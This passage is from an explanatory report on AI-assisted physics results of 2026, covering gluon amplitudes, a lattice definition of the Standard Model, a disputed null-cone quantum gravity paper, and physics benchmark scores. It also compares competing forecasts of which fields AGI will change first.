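| 3, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three amplitudes add up to zero, as a general rule for gluons requires. This is a useful check because it isn't obvious from the formula.

A more capable, unreleased OpenAI model proved the formula, which took 12 hours according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). The proof shows that when all the outgoing frequencies are positive, one group of terms in the step-by-step rule always contains a zero. Only one term remains, and it can be rewritten as the product above. The physicists then spent a week checking the solution by hand. They also confirmed that when one gluon's energy falls to zero, the amplitude for n gluons turns into the one for n − 1, as it must.

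Guevara and colleagues credit AI with the general formula and its proof, but they don't say who simplified the smaller cases. Once those cases were in product form, the pattern was fairly easy to extend. Proving the formula was harder, but the proof is short enough for other physicists to follow.

*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends the result to gravitons, the particles that should carry gravity in a quantum theory. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* lists several of the same authors. A technical review from August, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), still derives that single-minus tree amplitudes are zero as a general rule, but notes the half-collinear exception.

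The exception may also resolve a puzzle in self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a simplified theory of gluons. Physicists expect a theory's tree diagrams to reproduce all its classical solutions. The self-dual theory has very complicated solutions, but its tree diagrams had seemed almost trivial. Guevara and colleagues raise the possibility that the new amplitudes account for those solutions.

No collider can measure these amplitudes in Klein space, because real spacetime has only one dimension of time. Even in ordinary spacetime, tree diagrams give only a first approximation. Krys explains in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider need predictions accurate to about 1%, which requires including diagrams with one, two or even three loops.

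### Why left-handed particles don't fit on a grid

The Standard Model has passed every kind of test over a huge range of energies, but physicists have never had a complete definition of it. They mostly use perturbation theory, which treats forces as small corrections to freely moving particles. This fails when the forces are strong, as they are inside the proton, whose mass comes mostly from the motion and interactions of its quarks and gluons.

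For the strong force, physicists can instead replace continuous spacetime with a grid of points, called a lattice, and compute the result directly. Lattice calculations have reproduced the proton's mass from first principles. But nobody had managed to put the whole Standard Model on a lattice, because the weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently.

The trouble begins with how a lattice represents motion. In continuous space, the equation for a massless particle contains its momentum p. On a lattice with spacing a, the simplest replacement for p is

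sin(ap) / a

This is close to p when p is small, but it is also zero at p = π/a, so a second, unwanted particle appears there. In four dimensions, all the sines are zero at 2⁴ = 16 points, which makes 15 unwanted particles. Some of them have the opposite handedness, so a theory meant to contain only left-handed particles also contains right-handed ones.

Kenneth Wilson removed the extra particles by adding the term (1 − cos(ap))/a, which is zero at p = 0 and 2/a at p = π/a, so the extra particles become very heavy as the lattice spacing a shrinks. But the term acts like a mass, so it mixes left-handed and right-handed particles. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that, under mild assumptions, no lattice can avoid extra particles and also keep the ordinary definition of handedness.

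Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a way round the theorem with "overlap" particles, which obey a slightly altered definition of handedness. The alteration disappears as the lattice spacing shrinks. The drawback is that the force fields on the lattice now affect which particle states count as left-handed.

Physicists calculate by adding up contributions from all possible force fields. Each contribution has a phase, an angle that determines how it combines with the others. Two equal contributions double if their phases match and cancel if their phases are opposite. The altered definition of handedness leaves the phase for each force field undetermined. Physicists have to choose all the phases so that they vary smoothly, depend only weakly on distant parts of the lattice, and respect gauge invariance, the symmetry on which the forces of the Standard Model are based. This problem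 stayed open for the full Standard Model for more than 25 years.

### What Craig and GPT-6 Astra proved

Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, published a solution in October. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) builds on work by Martin Lüscher, who had solved the problem for simpler forces like electromagnetism. Lüscher started from any given field and shrank it smoothly to zero, tracking the phase along the way.

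That doesn't work for the strong and weak forces, because their fields act on themselves. The strength of such a field has one part proportional to the potential and another proportional to its square. Suppose the two parts are 10 and −10 and cancel. Halving the potential changes them to 5 and −2.5, so the total strength rises from 0 to 2.5. The method allows only fairly smooth fields, so shrinking a field can make it too rough to handle.

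Craig's strategy was to keep the field unchanged and make the lattice finer, first with a third of the original spacing, then a ninth, and so on. Comparing each lattice with the next then gives the phase that needs to be corrected. Suppose that going around a closed loop of force fields changes the phase by 40° on the original lattice, 10° on the next, 2° on the one after, and eventually 0°. The differences, 30°, 8° and so on, add up to 40°. This sum is the right correction for the original lattice, provided the remaining phase goes to zero.

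The sum converges even though cutting the spacing to a third gives 81 times as many points in four dimensions, each of which could add something. The contributions shrink fast enough because of a cancellation among the Standard Model's particles. This is closely related to the requirement that the cubes of hypercharges cancel, which the Albert system had to satisfy. One full family of particles produces the cancellation, which an arbitrary selection usually wouldn't.

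Craig had not been able to prove that his strategy worked in every case. Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), which summarises an article by Craig, reports that GPT-6 Astra found the right way to carry force fields over to the finer lattices. Astra also showed that the comparisons converge, and led the work on the detailed proof. Craig and Astra went through several rounds of revision with outside experts. Craig calls Astra "essential to this result" and says the same of the human experts.

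#### How they checked it

The proof got much more scrutiny than most physics preprints. Lattice specialists Maarten Golterman, Andreas Kronfeld and Yigal Shamir reviewed it and asked probing questions. Astra also translated the mathematical statements into Lean, which accepted every step. Lean can't check whether the formal statements match the ones in the paper, and Craig left that check to AI agents too.

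Craig and Astra also ran two tests without Lean. They built a similar theory in two dimensions, where they could calculate some of the phases directly and compare them. They then derived the four-dimensional result by a second route and got the same answer, up to differences the theory allows. Craig thinks reaching a result by different methods may be the most convincing check in theoretical physics, because a faulty step in a proof is only one of many things that can go wrong there.

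#### An answer in principle

In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, published on 15 November, Craig presents the construction as a candidate definition. Newsroom America reports that he calls it "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". The proof shows that suitable phases exist, but nobody has turned it into an efficient program. It also covers only sufficiently smooth fields, and researchers don't yet know how strict that limit must be in a real simulation.

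There are open questions of principle too. Craig has not shown that the construction satisfies reflection positivity, a condition that guards against negative probabilities. The lattice also has to go away in the end. Physicists want to shrink the spacing to zero and get a well-defined theory of interacting particles in continuous spacetime, which the October paper doesn't do. Craig thinks OpenAI's recent proof that Yang–Mills theory exists supplies the missing piece. (Yang–Mills theory describes force fields like the gluon's.)

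This is an impressive result, and the division of labour is fairly clear: a person chose the problem and the strategy, and the model made the strategy work. Even a complete success would only define a theory that physicists already have. It would let them calculate more of the Standard Model's predictions, which might one day differ from experimental results.

### Chandrasekaran's quantum gravity from light cones

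The third paper is about quantum gravity, the problem that Hassabis talks about most. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), an 83-page paper posted on 25 November 2026, proposes a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions. Venkatesa Chandrasekaran is a physicist at Stanford University who also works on OpenAI's reasoning team. He developed several of the calculations and proofs over months of exchanges with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. That is a lot for one physicist, but about 0.3% of the tokens that OpenAI's agents used on the equations of fluid flow.

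The paper drew a great deal of attention, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman both shared it. People on social media wrongly announced that AI had found a theory of everything. Even if the paper is right, it covers only empty spacetime and gravitational waves, without matter or the other forces.

#### The construction

Physicists can quantise small ripples on a fixed spacetime, but calculations beyond the first approximation give infinite results that they can't remove in the usual way. Chandrasekaran wants a theory that doesn't start from a fixed spacetime.

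His basic region is a causal diamond, which contains every event that a light signal from one event can reach in time for another signal to get to a second event. If the two events are striking a match and blowing it out one second later, the diamond in flat spacetime extends half a light-second, or about 150,000 kilometres, in every direction. Its boundary consists of two light cones, one formed by light spreading out from the first event and the other by light converging on the second. They meet at a sphere that physicists call the corner.

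The construction then goes roughly as follows:

1. Describe the gravitational field on the light cones instead of throughout space at one moment. Einstein's equations restrict which starting data are allowed, and on a light cone these restrictions are easy to solve one ray at a time. What remains is two functions along each ray, which correspond to the two kinds of gravitational wave, and some data at the corner.
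2. Turn these quantities into quantum ones. Classically, a position q and its matching momentum p satisfy qp = pq. In the quantum theory, qp − pq = iħ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant.
3. Join neighbouring diamonds by adding up over all the quantum states on their shared boundary, until they cover the whole spacetime.

In atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a physics blogger asked Anthropic's Claude how there can be a diamond before anyone has fixed the shape of spacetime. Claude answered that Chandrasekaran fixes only how the pieces of the boundary connect and requires light to travel along them. Each possible spacetime then has its own light cones and its own diamond.

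The origin of the idea is less clear than in Craig's case. Claude cited a Brazilian report in which Chandrasekaran described his part as choosing the question, setting the physical assumptions and judging the answers. Claude also noted that physicists, including Chandrasekaran, had already worked on quantising gravity on light cones.

#### What the theory recovers and what it adds

A quantum theory of gravity should reproduce what physicists already believe. Chandrasekaran derives Einstein's equations as an approximation, along with the first quantum correction to them. He also obtains the standard formula for a black hole's entropy, a measure of how many internal states it could have. In suitable units, it is

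S = A / (4 l²)

where A is the black hole's surface area and l is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. He then gets the next term, which is proportional to the logarithm of the area and agrees with an earlier calculation by Ashoke Sen.

The new results include a finite answer for the creation and destruction of a pair of gravitons. The usual method, which expands everything in powers of the strength of gravity, G, gives infinity for the same process. A simple sum can behave like this. Add up

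1 / (k × (1 + Gk))

for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on for ever. With G = 0.01, the total is about 5.19. But if you expand each term in powers of G first, the leading part is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The infinity comes from the method and not from the quantity itself. Physicists have long hoped that something similar is true of gravity.

Chandrasekaran also concludes that a causal diamond of limited size has only a finite number of independent quantum states, so its area can take only certain values. He argues that gravitational waves bend light rays toward each other, which changes how far along a ray the corner lies. A limit on the diamond's size therefore limits the waves inside it.

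No experiment could soon check any of the results in the abstract. The steps in area should be extremely small, since the natural unit is the square of the Planck length, around 10⁻⁷⁰ square metres. Loop quantum gravity, an older approach, also has discrete areas, so finding them would not by itself distinguish the new theory from it. The logarithmic term would also be hard to check. Nobody has measured even the main entropy term, which is about 10⁷⁷ for a black hole as heavy as the Sun, while the logarithm is about 180.

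### Physicists' objections

Jonathan Oppenheim, who works on a competing approach called postquantum gravity, responded within a day or so in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026). He calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but writes that the paper "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He accepts that the classical part, in which the restrictions on a light cone can be solved exactly, looks sound, but he objects to the quantum part.

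One of Oppenheim's objections is the general one that Chandrasekaran works backwards, starting from a classical theory and turning its variables into quantum ones, when nature was quantum all along. The procedure is also ambiguous. In classical physics, q²p² and (qp)² are equal, but in quantum theory they differ because qp and pq do. Different choices can lead to different theories. Solving Einstein's restrictions before quantising adds another choice, and Oppenheim expects that imposing them afterwards would give a different answer. He says the paper includes no check of this.

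He has three more specific complaints:

- **Entropy.** Chandrasekaran doesn't get the black hole formula by counting internal states, as Oppenheim thinks a full theory should. He uses an older mathematical argument, which depends on the claim that a region has finitely many states. According to Oppenheim, the proof of that claim assumes that a quantity called the trace is finite. In simple cases the trace counts states, so this would be assuming the conclusion.
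- **Symmetry.** General relativity works the same way however you label the points of spacetime. Oppenheim says that Chandrasekaran imposes this as an axiom, without showing that the axioms are consistent or that any theory satisfies them.
- **The classical limit.** The derivation of Einstein's equations uses a quantum Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how things change with time. Oppenheim says Chandrasekaran never constructs it.

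The paper contains partial answers. In an appendix, Chandrasekaran says he shows that his formulation of gravity satisfies a set of axioms for joining regions of spacetime, although those may not be all the axioms Oppenheim has in mind. He also derives a classical Hamiltonian and gives a rule for turning classical quantities into quantum ones. But such a rule doesn't guarantee a well-behaved operator, especially for a field, which can vary in infinitely many ways.

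The missing Hamiltonian seems the most serious of these problems, because the claim that the sums over states are finite may depend on it too. In the atdotde exchange, Claude traced that claim to a standard inequality. If a_k and b_k are the amplitudes for getting into and out of the k-th intermediate state, then

|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … ≤ √(|a₁|² + |a₂|² + …) × √(|b₁|² + |b₂|² + …)

In any quantum theory whose probabilities add up to 1, both square roots are at most 1, so the sum is finite. This is correct but not specific to this theory. The hard part is showing that the theory has a rule for change over time that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. If Chandrasekaran has not constructed such a rule, the inequality does not apply to the theory.

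Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this kind of theory and check the paper against them. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, avoids seven, removes six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim agrees with the overall verdict but has not checked every detail, so the count deserves no more trust than the paper's own AI-assisted calculations. The atdotde author, who only skimmed the paper before questioning Claude, was milder, concluding that important issues remain before anyone can claim success.

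VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described the preprint as "unverified and actively contested". That description is still fair, and it is too early for a final verdict because specialists have had less than two weeks with Chandrasekaran's 83 pages. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri recalls that other physicists took only months to find fatal flaws in Nobel laureate Steven Weinberg's proposal to change quantum mechanics. The worst flaw was that it would allow faster-than-light messages.

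Oppenheim's complaints about the trace and the Hamiltonian are mathematical, so a Lean version of the proof would help. An author must state every assumption in Lean, which would show whether the proof assumes its conclusion. Craig formalized the mathematical part of his paper in this way. Oppenheim writes that physics has nothing like Lean, which is true for the question of whether a theory describes nature.

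### Scores on research-level physics problems

The CritPt benchmark tests how well models do physics on their own, which papers by experts working closely with a model don't show. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues) introduced it in September 2025. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 problems, each about as hard as a first research project for a good graduate student, according to The Decoder. The problems are unpublished, so models can't have memorised the solutions. Each has a definite answer, such as a number or a formula, which a computer can check.

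| When | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9.1% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 30.6% |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 35.7% |

The first score comes from The Decoder, the second from Hugging Face's *physics-intern* and the third from Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*. In late 2025, the second-best model, GPT-5.1, scored 4.9%. The best score then more than tripled in about half a year, but it has risen by only five percentage points since May. The leading model still fails on almost two-thirds of the problems.

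Small score differences on CritPt mean little. Fable 5.2 scored 35.7% on one setting and 35.4% on a higher one, a gap of about a fifth of one problem. The benchmark also breaks its problems into roughly 190 smaller steps, according to Epoch AI. A model can get many of these steps right and still miss the final answer.

Another test, *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan et al., 2026), covers the physics of solids and other systems of many interacting particles. It includes 18 problems that none of the 17 models tested could solve. Some of the wrong answers broke basic symmetries, an error a physicist would usually notice at once. Newer models may do better.

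The 36% score on CritPt and Craig's paper come from very different situations. On CritPt, a model has to reach the right answer without a physicist's help. Craig and Chandrasekaran worked with Astra for a long time, and Craig had specialists to point out mistakes. A model that is wrong most of the time can still be very useful if someone can tell which answers are right, so there is reason to worry about papers whose authors can't.

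### Using AI in everyday research

Alex Lupsasca, an OpenAI physicist who co-wrote the gluon paper, says in Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics* that GPT-5 took 30 minutes to reproduce one of his best papers, which had taken him a very long time to come up with. Reproducing a result is easier than finding it, because somebody has already chosen a question that has a good answer. Still, if a model can do the calculation in half an hour, a physicist has time to try many more questions.

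Andrew Strominger of Harvard, another author, nicknamed OpenAI's internal model "Super Chat". The Harvard Gazette describes AI as the team's fifth collaborator. The physicists took far longer to check the proof than the model took to find it.

Checking papers could become the bottleneck for the whole field. The atdotde blogger complains that nobody has time to read papers any more, and had Claude read Chandrasekaran's. Oppenheim expects a flood of "quantum gravity slop". He wants physicists to agree on tests that any new theory has to pass, such as deriving the right entropy by counting states, and to publish the obstacles facing their own approaches. A list of these tests and obstacles would help human referees and give an AI system some of the objective function that quantum gravity lacks.

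Oppenheim writes that AI will probably succeed at quantum gravity eventually, and that the errors in the next wrong paper may be harder to detect.

### No new theory confirmed by observation

None of the three papers presents a new theory of nature that observations have confirmed. The gluon formula is a new consequence of an old theory, and it applies in a spacetime that doesn't exist. Craig and Astra have made substantial progress towards defining another old theory. Only Chandrasekaran proposes new physics, and specialists dispute whether his proposal is a consistent theory.

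If his theory turns out to be consistent, it will still need a measurable prediction that differs from those of its rivals. Quantum gravity has no unexplained measurement comparable to Mercury's orbit, which general relativity explained, so the shortage of data that Amodei described would remain.

The papers are better evidence about another part of Hassabis's hope, that AI can work alongside great human scientists on the next level of physics. Craig's project already looks a lot like that, years before the date Hassabis gives for AGI. The models haven't yet shown that they can choose which problems to work on. In the two cases where the division of labour is clearest, people chose the problem and AI did much of the mathematics that followed.

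## Competing forecasts of what AGI will change first

By early December 2026, no prominent researcher or forecaster appears to have publicly responded to Hassabis's idea that AGI should be applied to physics first. Reporters instead compared his date for AGI with other people's. People were already disagreeing about what AI would change first before the profile was published. Some expect AI research to change first, while others expect most of the value to come from ordinary work or medicine.

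### Reactions to the October profile

Kanchwala cited a Startup Fortune article that set Hassabis's date beside a forecast by Amodei, who had predicted that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two to three years. Amodei said this at Davos in January 2025, 21 months before the profile, so he wasn't replying to Hassabis, and his forecast was about timing rather than physics. It pointed to a date between January 2027 and January 2028, earlier than Hassabis's window of late 2028 to late 2029.

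程 collected several more opinions. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast on 6 September that he thought AGI was already here. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said on 24 September that superintelligence might still be five to ten years away. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thought that in the best case researchers might show within five years that they were on the right path. 程 doesn't present any of these opinions as a reply to Hassabis, and none is about physics. They also aren't all directly comparable, since superintelligence would require much greater capabilities than AGI.

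The following month, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, moved forward the date he had predicted for AGI for almost two decades, VentureBeat reports. But we can't infer from a new date which field AGI would change first.

### Ordinary work before research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett come closest to contradicting Hassabis's "science first" prediction. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), written at the research group Epoch AI, they argue that AI's main economic effect will come from doing a wide range of ordinary jobs, and they expect much less from faster research and development (R&D). Both soon left to co-found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a stake in being right.

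One of their arguments is about size. Research is a small part of the economy, and it adds only modestly to growth in any one year. As an illustration, suppose that workers' pay makes up 60% of national income and that research raises output by 1% a year. If AI made every worker 10% more productive, output would rise by about

1.10^0.6 − 1 ≈ 5.9%

If AI instead doubled the pace of research, output would grow by an extra 1% a year and would take almost six years to catch up with the gain from broad automation. After that, faster research would be ahead, so which raises output more depends on how many years you count. But the gains from broad automation could also compound if companies spent the extra output on more AI workers.

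Erdil and Barnett also argue that research takes much more than abstract reasoning. Researchers run equipment, work with colleagues and keep long projects on track. The two think that by the time AI can do all of this, it will also be able to do most other jobs.

Hassabis's strict definition of AGI helps the case of forecasters who doubt that science will change first. A system with every human mental ability could do a company's accounts on the same day it could start work on quantum gravity. Which field changes first would then depend on things outside the system, such as how quickly an accountant's clients trust it and how long physicists take to build a detector.

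The argument about skills is weaker when AI automates only part of a scientist's work. Craig's lattice paper required a model that could find and prove mathematical steps, but not one that could run a laboratory. AI can therefore change part of a science well before it can replace a scientist. Erdil and Barnett could accept this and still be right about the economic effects, because a proof about lattices earns almost nothing.

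### AI research before everything else

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects AI companies to automate their own work first. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach this milestone and still employ many engineers, because the milestone depends only on which of the two the company would give up.

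The group's original model estimated the date from tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The forecasters used these results to estimate how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) an Automated Coder would require.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in its next update. Hassabis's forecast range for AGI begins in late 2028, so if both forecasts are right, AI will probably have taken over coding at the leading companies before it can invent a theory of physics.

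This group expects AI research to change first because better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI. In the group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (2025), AI masters coding, then AI research, and then nearly everything else. On this view, physics changes late but quickly, because the system that works on it is already far beyond human level.

Automating the code isn't enough to start a fast loop. If a share f of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

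1 / (1 − f)

If coding is half of the work, automating it can at most double the speed of research. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to do at least 90% of the work, including choosing experiments. Experiments also need computer chips, so having ten times as many ideas doesn't let a company run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. This forecast therefore depends heavily on whether AI can choose experiments well.

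### The pace of institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

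Narayanan and Kapoor used electricity to make a similar point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their factories around electric power, which took decades.

Hassabis expects much faster change. 澎湃新闻 reported that he said at Stanford that AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, fitting a century of change into a decade. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that faster invention doesn't make hospitals, courts or universities reorganise ten times as fast.

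They don't rank fields, but their view also suggests an order in which AI will change them. AI should spread fastest where one person can start using it without permission and check the results alone. A programmer can install a coding agent and test its code the same day, but a hospital can't adopt an AI's treatment plan that easily. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In much of theoretical physics, one person with a laptop can start using AI, but the results are hard to check. No quick test shows whether a new theory of gravity is true, for example.

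### Biology and medicine

Amodei expects some of the greatest benefits in biology and medicine. In his 2024 essay, he wrote that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He thinks much of the progress in biology has come from a fairly small number of tools and techniques, such as gene editing, invented by a small number of researchers. Millions of capable AI researchers could therefore produce such tools much more often. He expects less in particle physics, where data is scarce.

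He has an answer to the objection that trials are slow. He argues that many take so long because the drugs barely work, and that a very effective drug can get through faster. The statistics support him. To detect a drug's benefit reliably, a simple trial needs roughly

16 / d² patients in each group

where d is the size of the benefit, measured against the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, and a strong one with d = 0.8 needs only 25.

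Safety testing limits how much AI can speed up drug development. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be about 95% confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. A better drug may cause fewer side effects, but showing that takes just as many patients. AI could therefore shorten the search for a treatment, and sometimes the testing of whether it works, more than the testing of whether it is safe.

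Like Hassabis, Amodei distinguishes the most important changes from the earliest ones. On a panel with Hassabis at Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of what software engineers do. He therefore expected software to change years before medicine.

### What had changed by December 2026

Software work had already changed. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought it would take another decade to make AI agents work properly. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer," according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* By December 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI labs.

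AI had also become good at choosing experiments, a part of AI research that many people expected to be difficult. In *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model decided what to try and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments, so a model couldn't win just by writing better code. They compared the results with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts did, and efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

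This result bears on Hassabis's belief that taste is the hardest part of science. A model can now beat experts at choosing the next experiment, at least when somebody else has set the task and a computer can run the experiment quickly. The result is less relevant to the kind of taste he cares about most, knowing what question to ask. But it is good evidence for the AI Futures Project's view, because it concerns the part of AI research that remains after coding.

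Mathematics changed even faster. In November, Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean code, after roughly six weeks of work with Anthropic's Claude. Luke Sernau and collaborators then rewrote it in about 76,000 lines, VentureBeat reports. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released computer-checked proofs that two important classes of algebraic problems differ, a question open since 1979. A 16-year-old student produced solutions to open problems in combinatorics with an AI system she ran from her laptop.

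Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. The survey measured expectations, not lost jobs, and worried people may have been more willing to answer. Even so, it is hard to think of a comparable shift among young physicists or biologists.

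#### Freelance work and call centres

The Remote Labor Index is a more direct test of Erdil and Barnett's forecast. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

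A score well below 100% can still change a market. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, an agent costs $10, and the client needs $30 worth of time to check the agent's work. If the client tries the agent first and hires the freelancer only when it fails, the average cost is

10 + 30 + (1 − success rate) × 200

At a 2.5% success rate, the expected cost is $235, so the client should go straight to the freelancer. At 41.3% it is about $157, a saving of 21%. The break-even point is 20%. These prices are invented, but they show how an agent can go from useless to worth trying within a year while still failing most of the time. This depends heavily on checking being cheap, because if it cost $80, even Fable 5.2 wouldn't be worth trying.

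Call centres have changed more slowly than AI demonstrations might suggest. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026) reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a fall of about 2% a year after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, though the timing alone doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left their jobs found others in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

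The fall isn't universal. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026) cites the Philippine industry association as saying that contact centres and related businesses there added about 60,000 workers in 2025. This slow and uneven pattern fits Kapoor and colleagues' view better than a forecast of sudden automation. But software and mathematics changed within months, so their view fits some fields better than others.

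### The ranking depends on the measure

Some of the disagreement among the forecasters is only apparent, because they measure different things. Erdil and Barnett count money, the AI Futures Project asks which job AI companies could automate first, and Amodei cares most about human health. When Hassabis talks about physics, he seems to care about how deep a discovery is.

The table ranks six fields by how much AI had changed them by early December 2026, with 1 for the earliest or largest change. Freelance work isn't listed separately because it overlaps with several of the six. The ranks are rough judgements, since nobody has measured all six fields in the same way.

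| Field | First major result | Share of practitioners affected | Money | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| AI research | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Customer service | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Biology and medicine | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Fundamental physics | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

For the first column, a major result is one that made specialists change their minds about what AI could do in their field. Biology ranks first by a wide margin because AlphaFold 2 did this in 2020. Coding agents did it for software in late 2025, and proofs such as the one about fluid flow did it for mathematics in 2026. Physics and AI research are almost tied, since Craig's paper and TasteVal both appeared in October 2026. Counting the gluon formula as major would move physics up. Customer service comes last because chatbots improved gradually, with no single breakthrough.

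The second column favours small fields whose members work mostly on computers. AI researchers at the leading labs use coding agents constantly, and most programmers elsewhere can do the same. Many biologists use AlphaFold, but many others do work to which it hardly applies. Call centre workers might rank higher if, instead of jobs lost, the column counted everyone who works alongside a chatbot. In fundamental physics, a few theorists have published striking work with AI, but much of the field still depends on experiments that take years.

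Measured by money, software will probably change first, because companies already pay heavily for coding agents. AI research is harder to value, since labs don't sell most of what they learn. But if a lab spends $1 billion a year on experiments, getting the same results 2.3 times as efficiently would save it about $565 million a year. Investors have given Isomorphic Labs billions of dollars, which puts medicine well ahead of mathematics on this measure, but they are paying for drugs that don't yet exist.

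The last column is the most likely to change. People already talk to chatbots when they call a company, whereas no AI-designed drug has full US approval yet. One successful cancer drug could move medicine to the top, but a confirmed theory of quantum gravity would probably leave physics last.

Physics does best in the first column, which is also the closest to what Hassabis said he wanted to do. But five of the six fields had their first major result without anything he would call AGI, and customer service changed without needing a major result. The answer to what AGI will change first may be rather uninteresting, because several fields will already have changed by the time it arrives.

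### How forecasters have done so far

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, did badly, as did the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated AI. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

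Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but his own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was also far too low. He had predicted a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

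This record is a reason to take Hassabis's shorter timeline seriously, since people who dismissed fast progress in 2025 were mostly wrong. But Hassabis was among those who slightly overestimated progress, and his forecasts for Isomorphic's first human trial have been too optimistic by at least a year. Revenue and mathematics scores can rise without clinical trials or particle accelerator experiments, so the fact that forecasters underestimated them is not good evidence that they have underestimated progress in medicine or experimental physics by a similar amount.

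Todd's findings are also mainly about speed. A forecaster could underestimate progress in every field and still be right about the order in which the fields change, or predict the date of AGI correctly and be wrong about what it changes first.

Experts can also change their minds quickly. Within two months, Karpathy went from expecting agents to need another decade of work to feeling left behind by them. 80,000 Hours asks what anybody could have learned in so short a time, and whether 2026 might be just another swing in mood. A year of real results in software and mathematics followed this change in mood. But the same habit of updating on the latest events could make people too confident that AI will progress in physics as it has in mathematics.

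### Has AGI already arrived?

If AGI already exists, we can look at what it has changed instead of forecasting it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", adding, "I think it might be about this model." Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the remark. 程 gives a less hedged version, in which Brockman announces that humanity has entered the AGI era.

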